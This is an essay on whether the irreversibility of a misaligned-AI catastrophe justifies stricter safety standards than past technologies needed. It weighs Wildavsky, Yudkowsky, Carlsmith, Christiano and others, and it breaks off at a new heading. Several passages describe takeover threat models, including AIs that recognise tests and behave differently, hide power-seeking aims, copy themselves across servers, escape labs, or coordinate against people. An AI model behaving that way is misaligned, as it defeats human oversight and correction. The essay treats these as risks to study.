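# Irreversibility as the difference between an AI catastrophe and past technological failures

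## The charge against strict AI safety standards and the reply from irreversibility

Irreversibility is one of the main reasons people give for holding advanced AI to stricter safety standards than earlier technologies. The dispute is over the standard of safety evidence a system must meet before anyone uses it. Some proposals set that standard high enough to stop development. Senator Bernie Sanders came out for a ban on superintelligent AI in September 2026, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would forbid any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has clear rules and a process for reviewing models.

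Critics of strict AI safety standards often object that a rule of "no trial without a prior guarantee of safety" would have stopped steam engines, aircraft and vaccines, all of which hurt people before engineers and doctors learned to make them safer. Supporters of strict standards commonly reply that people survived those failures and fixed the faults, whereas a misaligned AI (one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend) might cause a failure that leaves nobody able to fix anything.

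### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

The objection is much older than the AI debate. In the early 2000s the British magazine *spiked* asked scientists which inventions would have failed a requirement to be guaranteed harmless, and the answers included vaccines, antibiotics, railways and aeroplanes. One scientist named the bicycle, so the trade magazine BikeBiz shared the list with its readers. Interviewed in *More sorry than safe* (O'Neill, 2004), the pathologist Sir Colin Berry made the same complaint about buildings, planes and medicine.

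The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the classic version of the charge days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter to the editor of *American Scientist*, he attacked what he took to be the new standard for technology, "No trials without guarantees against error". He wrote that the steam engine would never have survived such a test. His book *Searching for Safety* (1988) turned the letter's argument into a general theory of risk. David W. Pearce had in fact proposed a standard of this kind, which would keep technologies out of use until someone had solved the problems they would create.

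In this theory, people discover safety by using things. First models are rarely reliable, but makers remove the faults as they gain experience, and later generations share the cost of finding them. Fewer trials leave fewer mistakes to learn from, so more errors stay uncorrected. Proving that no harm will occur is also extremely expensive, because somebody has to rule out one hypothetical after another. Meanwhile, the old hazards continue to hurt people. *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990), a review of the book, quotes its criterion of choice as "net benefit" instead of "no harm".

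Wildavsky contrasted anticipation, which tries to prevent dangers, with resilience, which is the capacity to recover from them. He thought heavy reliance on anticipation could make disasters worse, because the cost of guarding against every conceivable risk drives out small producers. The few large organisations that remain all respond the same way, so they are all wrong at once when something unexpected happens.

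Wildavsky did not reject anticipation outright. In his letter, he called for a balance between the two, with protection against the most likely or most dangerous evils, and said he would want to limit nuclear power if it seemed likely to dominate the energy industry. As Short reads the book, anticipation is the better strategy when people can predict the change well and know what to do about it. Wildavsky also accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm.

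The part of Wildavsky's theory that matters most for AI is his rule of sacrifice, which holds that the stability of a whole system depends on its parts taking risks. When a firm or a reactor design fails, everyone else learns from it, but this works only if others survive the failure. Short pointed out a related weakness, that backups only help if one part can fail without bringing down the others, and large, tightly coupled systems often don't meet that condition. In the 1979 letter, Wildavsky mocked the refusal of risk with a parody of a line from a 1930s gangster film, "your first mistake will be your last", which people who fear misaligned AI think is a fair description of their problem.

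### The same argument about AI

In late 2025, Liron Shapira hosted *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate that updates the old argument. Tegmark is an MIT professor and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which had called that October for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Ball helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

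Ball's argument is close to Wildavsky's. He said the American aviation regulator asks manufacturers for positive statements about a plane's parts, such as that a turbine blade's material meets a technical standard, rather than proof that the plane won't crash. Such standards come from experience, and regulators who try to set them beforehand tend to write burdensome and unrealistic rules. Ball added that nobody can find out whether a superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it, and that a ban would leave this research to a sanctioned monopoly.

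Tegmark conceded that people had learned from their mistakes with past technologies such as cars, which led to many deaths before seat belts, traffic lights and speed limits were introduced. But he argued that technology keeps growing in power, and that past some threshold learning from mistakes "goes from being a good strategy to being a bad one". He put hydrogen bombs beyond that threshold and superintelligence further still. When Ball said that courts could hold a reckless developer liable, Tegmark asked who would collect the damages if everyone were dead. Ball agreed that liability fails in that case, but he didn't think anyone had given persuasive evidence of how extinction would come about, so much of their disagreement is about probability.

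Tegmark was asking for a limit on risk, not a guarantee of safety. His model was nuclear licensing, in which, as he described it, a company must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before it may start building. *The Paralyzing Principle* (*Regulation*, 2002) makes a similar distinction about the Precautionary Principle, the idea that regulators should avoid steps that create a risk of harm. It argues that no reasonable person could object to the weak versions and that only the strong ones would upend regulatory policy. The charge about steam engines is a strong objection to demanding certainty but a much weaker one to setting a numerical limit on risk, although Ball could still ask where the numbers for a new kind of AI would come from.

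### The reply in four premises

Set out in full, the reply from irreversibility runs:

1. Past technologies became safe through failures that people survived and corrected.
2. Some failures of misaligned AI would remove that possibility.
3. Such failures are likely enough to matter, and experience with weaker systems cannot rule them out.
4. When a failure cannot be corrected, the pre-deployment bar should rise.

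The general idea predates worries about present AI systems. *Existential Risks*, a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, defined an existential risk as one where an adverse outcome would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He argued that humanity's habits for dealing with danger come from car accidents, epidemics, wars and disasters such as Chernobyl and Bhopal, which happened often enough for people to learn from them. With an existential risk "there is no opportunity to learn from errors", so waiting to see what happens and limiting the damage cannot work. AI was one of many risks Bostrom listed. He ranked "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth among the ways the world might end suddenly, behind the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in.

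In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) made the point for a wider public, arguing that existential risks call for "foresight rather than trial and error" because they allow no second chances. But he also told Andy Fitch in an interview that institutions that take to heart the idea that they must never fail, even once, may overreach and so diminish humanity's potential in a different way. This is a large concession to Wildavsky. Eliezer Yudkowsky's stronger version of the argument, that humanity gets only one critical try at aligning a powerful AI, leaves less room for that concession.

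*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), made the claim specifically about AI, warning that without sufficient caution "we may irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems". Training signals capture the intended goals imperfectly, they argued, so a system may learn undesirable ones. To pursue them, it might win people's trust, acquire money, copy itself across servers around the world and exploit security holes in the software that runs banks, supply chains and armies. The twenty-five authors include two of the most prominent researchers in the field, but they offer only a mechanism and a judgement that it is plausible, and they say that researchers lack consensus on how exactly such risks arise.

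Their paper also gives the usual argument for the third premise. Tests can show that a system has a dangerous capability, but they cannot reliably show that it lacks one, because the capability may appear in a slightly different setting or after further training. A capable system might also behave differently when it is being evaluated. Ball told Shapira he doubted that any leading company would release a model that seemed likely to threaten the US government. If Bengio and colleagues are right about testing, a company could intend to hold such a model back and still fail to recognise it. They conclude that developers should carry the burden of proof by making a structured case that their plans keep risk "within acceptable limits", which again is less than a guarantee.

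### What "irreversible" has to mean

People use the word for at least three different things, and the reply works with only one of them.

Irreversibility can mean a harm that nobody can undo, such as a death or the loss of a species. This definition doesn't distinguish AI from cars and aircraft, which also caused irreversible harm. Seat belts prevented later deaths but could not reverse earlier ones. Bostrom handled the problem by sorting risks by scope as well as severity. A risk is "terminal" for a person, a people or the whole species if it destroys them or cripples them permanently, and "endurable" if they can recover or cope. A world war fought with conventional weapons is terminal for those it kills and may be terminal for a persecuted ethnic group, yet humanity could eventually recover from it.

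Irreversibility can also mean that nobody can withdraw a technology. Ball gave Shapira the example of a company called Lumina, which released an engineered bacterium that people brush onto their teeth to prevent cavities. By Ball's account, they then carry it for life and pass it on to everyone they kiss. A recall would not achieve much, but people can still study the bacterium, warn others and look for a treatment. Short thought that biotechnology as a whole could no longer be contained by 1990, and he sided with Wildavsky for that reason, since it makes sense to cope with problems as they arise once prevention is no longer possible. Before a technology is released, however, the fact that it can't be withdrawn later is a reason to be careful.

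The argument depends on people losing the means of correction, which are the people, institutions and technical channels through which faults are noticed, stopped and repaired. An outcome is unrecoverable when humanity can no longer correct the error and resume a future of its own choosing. This is a stricter condition than loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a system. If engineers lose control of an AI and regain it three days later, that is the kind of accident Wildavsky wanted people to learn from.

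People can lose the means of correcting an AI without anyone dying. Bengio and colleagues point out that an AI does not need to plot for influence that people freely give it. Companies, governments and militaries may feel forced to use AI widely and cut back on expensive human checking to avoid losing to competitors who do. Different kinds of irreversibility can also reinforce one another. A system that has copied itself onto thousands of servers is hard to withdraw, and may use that position to block human intervention. The claim that such a system is beyond correction still needs separate evidence.

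### Three endpoints

Ord classifies existential catastrophes by the outcome humanity is locked into: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a world where civilisation survives in a terrible form. For misaligned AI, the corresponding outcomes are extinction, collapse without recovery, and permanent disempowerment.

Bostrom's example of extinction is still the plainest. Someone tells a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

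Collapse without recovery means that some people survive but can never rebuild. Ord described to Fitch a catastrophe that ruins the environment so badly that the survivors and their descendants remain foragers forever. This is probably the least likely of the three. Grey and Segerie (2025), in the textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, mention irrecoverable collapse only in a footnote, where they call it possible but extremely unlikely.

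In permanent disempowerment, humans survive but lose for good any real influence over the course of civilisation. For example, AI systems might run the companies, ministries and armies while people go on voting without any effect on what those systems do. In the same interview with Fitch, Ord compares this to the position of chimpanzees, which are intelligent but at the mercy of humans. Whether this would be an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects, could depend on how the AI systems treat people. A comfortable version might not qualify, but it would still be unrecoverable, because nobody could reverse the arrangement if it turned out to be a mistake.

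### Which evidence bears on which premise

The claim that past technologies became safe through survivable failures is a historical one, and it may not be entirely true. Ord opens his book with the Soviet submarine B-59, whose captain wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban Missile Crisis and had the political officer's consent. The flotilla commander, Vasili Arkhipov, happened to be on board and refused. If nuclear weapons already allowed a mistake with no second chance, AI would not be the first technology to do so.

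Studies of AI scenarios help assess whether misaligned AI could destroy the means of correction, and how many of the feared outcomes would involve that loss. Incidents with deployed systems are also useful because they show what operators had to do to stop a fault and undo its effects.

The third premise needs two kinds of support: forecasts of whether unrecoverable failures are likely enough to matter, and mathematical results on whether learning from weaker systems could ever rule the danger out. Without some estimate of likelihood, the argument would condemn nearly any invention, because a determined critic can always attach a minute chance of doom to it. Wildavsky was already complaining in 1988 about reasoning in which the smallest probability of irreversible disaster outweighs everything else. Experience is also hard to rely on. Ord's rough estimate, given to Fitch, was that pinning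 down a one per cent risk by experiment might take a thousand trials and ten failures, but with an existential risk no trials can follow the first failure. "If experience is unsafe, only theory is left", Wildavsky wrote, and he thought theory would produce an endless list of imaginary evils. Short, by contrast, thought poor theory was a large part of why predictions about risk were so bad, and that more effort should go into basic science.

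The last premise is partly a value judgement, so evidence alone cannot settle it. Economic models can estimate how much stricter the standard should be by comparing the benefits that delay postpones with the option value of waiting, which is what people gain by putting off an irreversible step until they know more. Biology and environmental law already have rules for irreversible harm, and the record of those rules shows whether a stricter standard can work in practice without becoming the blanket prohibition that Wildavsky feared.

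## The argument that humanity gets only one critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defends the strongest version of the reply from irreversibility. He argues that alignment, the work of giving an AI the aims its developers intend, has to succeed the first time anyone runs an AI capable of killing everyone. He calls this the first critical try, critical because failure would prevent any further attempt.

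The best-known statement of the idea is the third item in *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster. Carlsmith (2024) quotes the passage and analyzes it in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*. Yudkowsky's examples of a dangerous AI include one that could pay a stranger to put together the ingredients for molecular machinery, and one that could build something smarter than itself on the computers it can hack. He accepts that people can "gather all sorts of information beforehand from less powerful systems", but argues that once they run a powerful system, a bad enough mistake leaves nobody alive to learn from it.

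Yudkowsky imagines that every time an AI destroyed everything, people could go back four years and try again. He thinks they would work out within a hundred years which ideas succeed. He therefore accepts that alignment may be possible, but argues that people usually solve problems this hard by failing repeatedly, which they can't do here.

Yudkowsky (2026) returned to the subject in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* because he thought other researchers kept answering a claim he had never made, that experiments on weaker AIs teach nothing. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, and "oneshotness" is his word for having only one try.) The essay is long and often rude about its opponents, but it explains the argument much more fully than the 2022 list did.

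### Two space probes and a line of forts

Viking 1, a NASA lander, had been working on Mars for six years when its battery began to deteriorate. Its designers had expected problems that no technician could reach to fix, so they had built it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982 engineers sent an update to protect the battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could not receive any further transmissions, including a repair, and NASA never regained contact.

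Yudkowsky concludes that a channel for corrections makes up for a system's inaccessibility only while the channel works. He compares the channel to an aeroplane's wings, which hold the plane up without making it weightless. The equivalent for AI is the developers' ability to retrain a system or switch it off, and a misaligned AI could have reasons to interfere with that ability.

NASA launched Mars Observer in September 1992 at a cost of $813 million and lost contact with it eleven months later, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve, collected in the feed lines and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had experience from earlier probes, could test equipment in vacuum chambers, and knew the relevant physics extremely well, but no test on Earth could have fully reproduced eleven months of slow leakage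 in zero gravity. Yudkowsky acknowledges that the earlier learning helped a great deal and that the mission would have failed sooner without it, but says it was not enough to prevent the failure.

Yudkowsky's third example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began building in 1929. French commanders thought an army would need at least three days, and probably a week, to get through the Ardennes forest, which would give them time to bring up troops. In 1940 the Germans came through too quickly, and France fell. Yudkowsky imagines a French official who denies that the country has only one try, because there will be many separate clashes with German soldiers and the invasion will arrive one battalion at a time. Both observations are correct, but France could not rebuild its defences between one battalion and the next, so everything it tried amounted to a single attempt at the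 war. Similarly, a shoe company will usually run out of money only once, however many times it redesigns its shoe.

The history behind the Maginot example is doubtful. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, drawing on the historian Bret Devereaux and others, argued that France built the forts to push any German attack towards Belgium, where the French army could fight one decisive battle. If that is right, France deliberately staked the war on a single battle. The example would then fit the idea of a critical try better, but it would be less useful for showing that people can fail to notice they face one.

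Another commenter observed that Germany also had only one try, and its plan worked. Viking 1 had landed on Mars, where nobody could repair it by hand, and had run there for six years before it failed. Yudkowsky chose three failures, which show how single attempts go wrong but not how often. Jackson Wagner, a former aerospace engineer, estimated in the comments that until about 2009, around half of all cubesats (very small satellites, some of them university projects) either never made contact after launch or went silent within days.

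Humanity as a whole could recover from each of the three losses. Yudkowsky acknowledges that Mars Observer was a single try only for the people who had staked their careers on it, since humanity was still there to build another probe. France regained its independence because other countries had survived to fight on. These cases fit Wildavsky's rule that parts may fail so long as the whole learns from them. Yudkowsky argues that a failure with superintelligence would destroy all of humanity, leaving no one to learn from it.

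### From safe experiments to dangerous systems

The central step of the argument is that people must build a theory of how to survive an AI able to kill them all, in Yudkowsky's words, "only from experiments that don’t kill everyone on Earth if they fail". The AIs in those experiments must be too weak to kill everyone, and if they reason correctly they will know it. The theory then has to hold for a stronger system, which may correctly judge that it would win a conflict with humanity.

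Yudkowsky thinks this difficulty is ordinary. Lending someone ten dollars doesn't show whether they can be trusted with a billion, because even a thief can see that ten dollars isn't worth stealing. He also imagines philosophers in a Greek city who want to choose a dictator by watching how a boy behaves. The boy knows that they are watching and that bigger people will punish him if he misbehaves, but neither will be true once he rules the city.

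Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a more technical version of the argument in the comments on *Irretrievability*. Rockets and cars don't detect whether they are being tested, so engineers can put a dummy of the right weight in the seat and expect the vehicle to perform as it would with a person. He asked readers to imagine a space capsule whose software contains a variable called "is_test", which equals 1 in every trial and 0 only when astronauts are aboard. The variable affects many other computations, and nobody can read the code. Developers are in roughly that position with an AI that can tell a staged situation from a real one. Kokotajlo added that even an AI with no intention of deceiving anyone might change once it is in use, because it would encounter ideas and arguments that never came up in testing.

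The argument makes two claims. One is that the first AI able to kill everyone will differ from every AI that people have safely tested, which is nearly true by definition. The other is that the difference will be so big that methods that worked before will fail. Yudkowsky supports the second claim by comparing it to the gap between a NASA test chamber and space, which was small and well understood yet enough to destroy Mars Observer. The gap between today's systems and a superintelligence is far larger, and researchers understand the inside of an AI far less well than NASA understood space. He considers the second claim so obvious that he hardly argues for it, and most of his critics' objections are to that claim.

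Yudkowsky responds to the suggestion that AI developers should copy NASA's extreme care, which often succeeds, by arguing that careful engineers succeed partly because they turn down projects that nobody knows how to do. An aerospace engineer asked to apply the methods of spaceflight to a contagious virus that stops ageing would refuse, because science has no good theory of what such a virus would look like. Yudkowsky believes that people understand ageing much better than they understand how a language model works. He therefore thinks that a strict safety process, applied honestly to superintelligence, would end in a decision not to build it, at least with present methods.

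### When a critical try is worth worrying about

Carlsmith, who was then working at the funder Open Philanthropy, accepts much of this but thinks the phrase "first critical try" makes some harmless situations sound alarming. Sipping from a new bottle of water is a critical try, because if the water contains a deadly poison, the drinker won't learn from the mistake. People drink anyway because poison is so unlikely. More generally, anyone who acts on an assumption that would be disastrous if false is making a critical try with respect to that assumption.

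A critical try becomes frightening when there is also some reason to expect failure. Carlsmith imagines a small, novel experiment near a supervolcano. If it somehow set off an eruption that ended humanity, nobody could learn from it. That alone is no reason to cancel the experiment if, on the evidence, an eruption is extremely unlikely.

Carlsmith uses the moon landing as an example of people getting something complicated right the first time. He says people generally manage this by practising in situations with lower stakes that are similar enough to teach them what they need. He thinks much of the worry about AI comes from the belief that no such practice is possible. He wants to keep that belief separate from the fact that the try is critical, because a person can accept the fact without holding the belief.

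Carlsmith also argues that "getting it right" doesn't necessarily require knowing how to stop an AI from pretending to be aligned. Suppose developers must decide whether to release an AI that seems aligned, and they can't tell whether it is pretending. Releasing it may be a serious gamble, but it won't necessarily kill them, because training might not produce this kind of deception at all. In that case, any way of going ahead would have been safe. He adds that going ahead in such ignorance would still be extremely frightening. This distinction makes little difference to a pre-deployment bar, because a regulator has to judge by the available evidence and can't count on luck.

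### Four kinds of decisive strategic advantage

Carlsmith ties the critical try to the first moment when AIs have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that they would succeed if they tried to take over from humanity. Until then, people are safe because AIs can't take over, but afterwards people are safe only if the AIs choose not to. Carlsmith distinguishes four forms of this advantage, according to who holds it and how much its holders would have to coordinate.

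| Kind of advantage | What disaster requires | How far people can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral: one AI could take over without help from other AIs | That AI tries | Avoidable if the rest of the world stays strong enough compared with every single AI |
| Coordinated: a group of AIs could take over together and is able to coordinate | All of them try, and they coordinate | Harder, because people will probably need some AIs to restrain others; preventing coordination could delay it |
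| Short-term correlated: humans would lose power if a group of AIs all grabbed for it within a short period | All of them do so in that period, possibly without any contact | Harder still, because preventing coordination is not enough |
| Long-term correlated: the same, but over a long period | All of them do so at some point in that period | Easier than the short-term kind, because people have time to notice and correct each case |

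Carlsmith counts copies of the same model as one agent if they are working towards the same outcome in the world, so a "single AI" might be a million copies running in different data centres.

The most obvious defence against the unilateral kind is to rely on other AIs, which leads to the coordinated kind. To stop a superintelligent hacker, people may need a superintelligent AI in charge of cybersecurity, and to supervise an assistant whose behaviour they can't understand, they may need another AI to watch it. The AIs could then take over together, though no single one could. Carlsmith sees some ways to reduce this dependence, such as AI tools that don't pursue goals of their own, ordinary technology whose properties humans can check, and kinds of defence that are naturally easier than attack. People could also deny AIs any private channel for conspiring. He expects this to help with systems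 somewhat more capable than humans, but much less with highly superintelligent ones.

AIs can also disempower people without conspiring. Carlsmith describes one AI that escapes from a laboratory and spreads across servers in one country, and a second that does the same elsewhere without knowing about the first. People may have dealt with the first escape before the second begins if the two are six months apart, but may not have time if they are days apart. Many AIs would be unlikely to do this at the same moment without a common cause, but there could easily be one. A war or natural disaster might make a grab for power more likely to succeed for all of them at once, or one AI's rebellion might lead others to join in the hope of a share of the power.

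Carlsmith concludes that some critical tries are avoidable, and that people should work to ensure that no single AI is ever able to take over. Yudkowsky objects that if a plan of this kind, in which several AIs keep one another in check, fails, everyone is dead and nobody can try another, so the plan is itself part of the single attempt. He also expects that sufficiently intelligent AIs would strike a bargain among themselves and leave humans out of it. The first objection is correct but doesn't count against Carlsmith, who never says that a balance of power removes the danger. With a balance of power, disaster would require many misaligned AIs instead of one, and they would have to turn on people together or at about the same time.

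A commenter on Carlsmith's post thought that all four kinds leave out the most likely near-term failure. People might start a process that they later can't or won't stop, such as handing more and more research to AI assistants. They could lose meaningful control this way before any AI was able to seize it. Bengio and colleagues gave a similar warning. A critical try might therefore not look like a decision to launch anything.

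### First try, last try or one of several

Some critics object to the word "first". General AI systems already exist, they are too weak to disempower humanity, and developers will build many more before any is strong enough. If a later system ends human control, "last try" would describe it better than "first try". It also wouldn't be entirely humanity's own try if earlier AIs did much of the research. The decision to spread AI through the economy may be irreversible in a milder sense, but that was also true of electricity.

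A commenter on *Irretrievability* made a similar complaint, saying he might as well call GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, our first try at surviving AI. He added that if "one shot" means only that extinction is permanent, it applies to every possible cause of extinction, and we learn nothing about AI in particular from it.

Another commenter answered that the label does describe something specific to AI, because having one critical try is different from having a time limit. If a large asteroid is on its way and there is time to launch two missions, the failure of one doesn't prevent the other. The asteroid sets a deadline, and the number of attempts depends on how fast people work. Launching a misaligned superintelligence would itself prevent another attempt, for instance by killing the people who would have made it.

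Kokotajlo treats "first" as a matter of degree. At one extreme is the first rocket to reach orbit, launched when nothing had left the atmosphere before. At the other is a flight to the space station in a capsule identical to ten that have already made the trip safely, with the crew as the only new element. Yudkowsky uses the word similarly in his essay. The Second World War was not France's first war with Germany, but it was the first one fought with the technology of 1940. In this sense "first" doesn't conflict with "last", because the system that ends human control could be the latest in a long series and still be very unlike the others in ways that matter.

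Surviving one critical try may only lead to the next. Carlsmith notes that developers might go on to build a still more powerful AI which also holds a decisive advantage, and that people won't necessarily know when any of these moments has arrived. Kokotajlo expects several during a rapid run of AI-driven AI research, in which each generation helps to build its successor. He put the chance of failing a single critical try at perhaps one in three, if the only other problem were the usual over-optimism about one's own project. Two independent tries at those odds already make failure more likely than not:

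$$1 - \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2 = \tfrac{5}{9} \approx 56\%$$

Another commenter extended this to an unlimited series of tries. Suppose that the chance of failure on the *n*th try shrinks only in proportion to 1/*n*. Those chances add up to infinity, so if the tries are independent, one of them will eventually fail. People would have to learn faster than that or stop after a limited number of tries. Kokotajlo expects the series to end, either in catastrophe or with AIs finding a form of alignment that carries over to all their successors. Yudkowsky also believes that an aligned AI above some level of ability could easily align the next one, though he isn't confident that a data centre full of AIs as capable as human geniuses would reach that level.

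### Does an AI attempting takeover also get one try?

If having only one try makes survival hard for humans, it should also make a takeover hard for a misaligned AI, which can't rehearse overthrowing humanity. One reader of the essay therefore asked whether the first takeover attempt would probably fail, giving people the warning that Yudkowsky says they won't get. Another pointed out that a single round tends to favour the weaker player, since the stronger player's advantage shows more reliably over a best-of-five match.

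The simplest of several replies from Yudkowsky's defenders was that ability matters more than practice when the gap is wide enough. An adult playing chess against a baby can expect to win even if allowed only one game. But this argument applies only to an AI far above human level. The first system to attempt a takeover might be only slightly superhuman, and as the original questioner said, human society is much less predictable than a chessboard.

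Another reply is that losing is worse for humanity than for AIs. An AI whose failed attempt goes unnoticed can try something else, and a later AI can try after an earlier one has failed. One commenter guessed that AIs might get between ten and a thousand attempts. But even an attempt that fails can ruin humanity. For example, an AI might release a virus that kills everyone and then be unable to keep its own machines running.

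Failed attempts would help people only if people noticed them and responded well. Some researchers plan for this with an approach called AI control, which tries to get useful work out of AIs that may be misaligned while limiting the damage they can do. These researchers count on the situation becoming easier once developers have caught an AI making an attempt. The reader who raised the objection was less hopeful, fearing that early attempts might be so clumsy that companies would cover them up or treat them as ordinary security problems, while later AIs learned from them. So the objection weakens the idea that the first misaligned AI to make a move must win, but people might still fail to use the extra chance.

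### Learning something and learning enough

The most influential objection came from Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI systems from human feedback. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) accused Yudkowsky of conflating two claims. Christiano accepts that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but rejects the claim that they can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then. He argued that researchers can already build small models of alignment failures, work toward standards for understanding the inside of an AI that they can't yet meet, and study theoretical questions. Sam Marks, another alignment researcher, had privately drawn up a similar list of disagreements, which he posted under Christiano's. He wrote that talk of a first critical try plays down the importance of trial and error on non-critical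 tries.

Yudkowsky's supporters say that this misses the question. In the comments on the 2026 essay, one of them compared it to a conversation in which Alice asks whether they will sell enough paintings to pay this month's rent, and Bob accuses her of forgetting that selling paintings brings in money. Alice knows that it does, and is asking whether it will bring in enough. Yudkowsky makes the same distinction about Mars Observer. His 2022 list also said that weaker systems would provide information, so Christiano overstated the case if he meant his criticism literally. But another commenter reread the list and found it extremely negative about the value of that information, so readers understandably came away with the stronger claim.

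Marks then restated his view without relying on any particular reading of Yudkowsky. At each level of AI capability there is some probability of a catastrophe that nobody can recover from, so there will be critical tries. That probability depends heavily on work done beforehand with weaker AIs, including alignment research, making the world harder to attack, and getting the weaker AIs to do useful research. How much this work helps depends on how long people have, how well they use the time, and how similar the weaker AIs are to the stronger ones. Marks said the essay had not changed his mind, because it shows that preparation can fall short but not how far short it is likely to fall.

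The two sides agree on a good deal. Yudkowsky, Christiano, Marks and Kokotajlo all expect at least one critical try, and Carlsmith thinks one is likely if AI development continues unabated. None of them believes experiments on weaker systems are worthless. Christiano even thinks powerful AI has a good chance of disempowering humanity deliberately and irreversibly, possibly in an abrupt coup.

He also sees a danger in how companies will use what they learn. People usually solve technical problems because failures force them to, but developers can probably build profitable AI without solving alignment, so nothing may force them to solve it until it is too late. He thinks this makes the problem vastly harder for institutions but not much harder scientifically. Kokotajlo described a version of this from several war games his group had run, in which slightly superhuman AIs told the head of their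 company that they couldn't reliably align the next model, and the company went ahead because its rivals would. These role-playing exercises show what informed people find plausible rather than what a real company would do, but they suggest that companies may not act on a lesson even when it is correct.

### How well lessons from weaker AIs carry over

Researchers still disagree about how much of the knowledge gained from weaker AIs will hold for stronger ones. Christiano expects a lot of it to hold because he thinks developers will keep training their systems as intelligence gradually increases, so their methods will never have to carry over from very weak AIs to very strong ones in a single leap.

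A comment under *a non review of if anyone builds it everyone dies* gives the usual answer, that people survive to learn from a failure only up to some point. The commenter writes, "Continuous motion between those points does not change the need to generalize across them." The commenter is right that the dividing line exists however slowly anyone approaches it. But gradual progress would make the last safe system more like the first dangerous one, and Christiano and Marks rely on that similarity.

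Kraus (2025) made the same point in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that an AI that people can safely test is "operating under a different regime" from one that could kill everyone. Kraus didn't see why they expected such a sharp divide. He suggested that they may be assuming a sudden jump in ability, like the one that separated humans from chimpanzees, and said that such a jump is far from certain.

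Their argument doesn't depend entirely on a jump in ability. Two AIs could be almost equally capable and have the same aims, yet behave differently because one correctly judges that a takeover would fail and the other that it would succeed. A small increase in ability would then produce a large change in behaviour. This can happen only if the weaker AI already wanted power and was hiding it, so it matters a great deal whether researchers can detect hidden aims in systems that are not yet dangerous. Christiano thinks they can study this kind of deception in advance, and that failing to solve it would kill them but solving it would let them see the remaining problems. Yudkowsky, by contrast, predicted in his 2022 list that many of the problems of superintelligence would not appear at safe levels of ability.

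Gradual testing isn't always informative, either. A commenter on *Irretrievability* describes a scientist who worries that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The scientist learns very little from setting off a bomb a tenth of the size, and then one a fifth of the size, unless there is some reason why the smaller explosions would reveal the danger. The forum post *Aligning AGI on the first critical try is plausible* uses the same fear to argue for optimism, since researchers had a good theory of the physics and so knew before the first test that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. Neither side thinks anyone has a comparable theory of what goes on inside an AI, and without one, people have to rely much more on experiments.

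The same forum post argues that when an AI does something people want, it usually keeps doing it as it becomes more powerful. Later versions of ChatGPT learned to write poetry and could still answer basic questions, and AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, never started playing chess as it got stronger. But AlphaGo could only play Go, while developers are building general AI to do many things. ChatGPT is better evidence, but only that abilities survive. It provides little evidence about whether good behaviour survives once an AI has much more to gain from behaving badly.

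Perhaps the most promising way to carry lessons forward is to have AIs do alignment research. Christiano expects AI to speed up this work considerably before it becomes catastrophically dangerous, and he points out that in most fields checking an idea is much easier than having it. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to discover alignment methods for a superintelligence would be too intelligent to trust, and that humans can't tell good proposals from bad ones. Kraus finds it hard to rule out an AI that is capable enough to produce useful ideas and aligned enough not to kill anyone. His position seems more reasonable, because it requires only that an AI make a useful contribution, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares describe one that solves the whole problem by itself.

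Kokotajlo suggested that developers could also improve the odds by making a critical try less of a first. They could run very realistic tests of the situation they are worried about, provided they can keep the AI from recognising them as tests. They could make the try less critical by adding layers of monitoring, so that one misaligned system can't bring about a catastrophe, or by giving AIs some reward for cooperating. He also has hopes for interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI, because it might help people catch a system going wrong while they can still stop it. Another commenter asked what good that would do if the company then carried on for fear of its competitors. Kokotajlo estimated an 80 or 90 per cent chance of failure if companies keep to their present plans and race one another, and a somewhat lower chance overall because governments might step in. He admitted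 that he had no good quantitative method behind these numbers.

Nobody in the exchange measured how well alignment methods transfer from AIs that can't take over to AIs that can, and nobody could have, because AIs that can take over don't exist yet. This difficulty was already apparent ten years earlier, when someone proposed to Yudkowsky that they treat the hardness of these problems as an empirical question. Yudkowsky (2016) replied that he was nervous about whether anyone could test their difference of opinion before the stage at which a mistake would be fatal.

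## Mathematical results on learning when a mistake can be permanent

Whether people can learn enough from safe experiments is partly a mathematical question. Computer scientists have proved several theorems about what trial and error can achieve when some mistakes are permanent. Most concern reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which a program (the agent) takes actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. The reasoning also applies to a society deciding whether to run a new kind of AI, to the extent that the society learns by trial and error.

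### Why the usual guarantees need a way back

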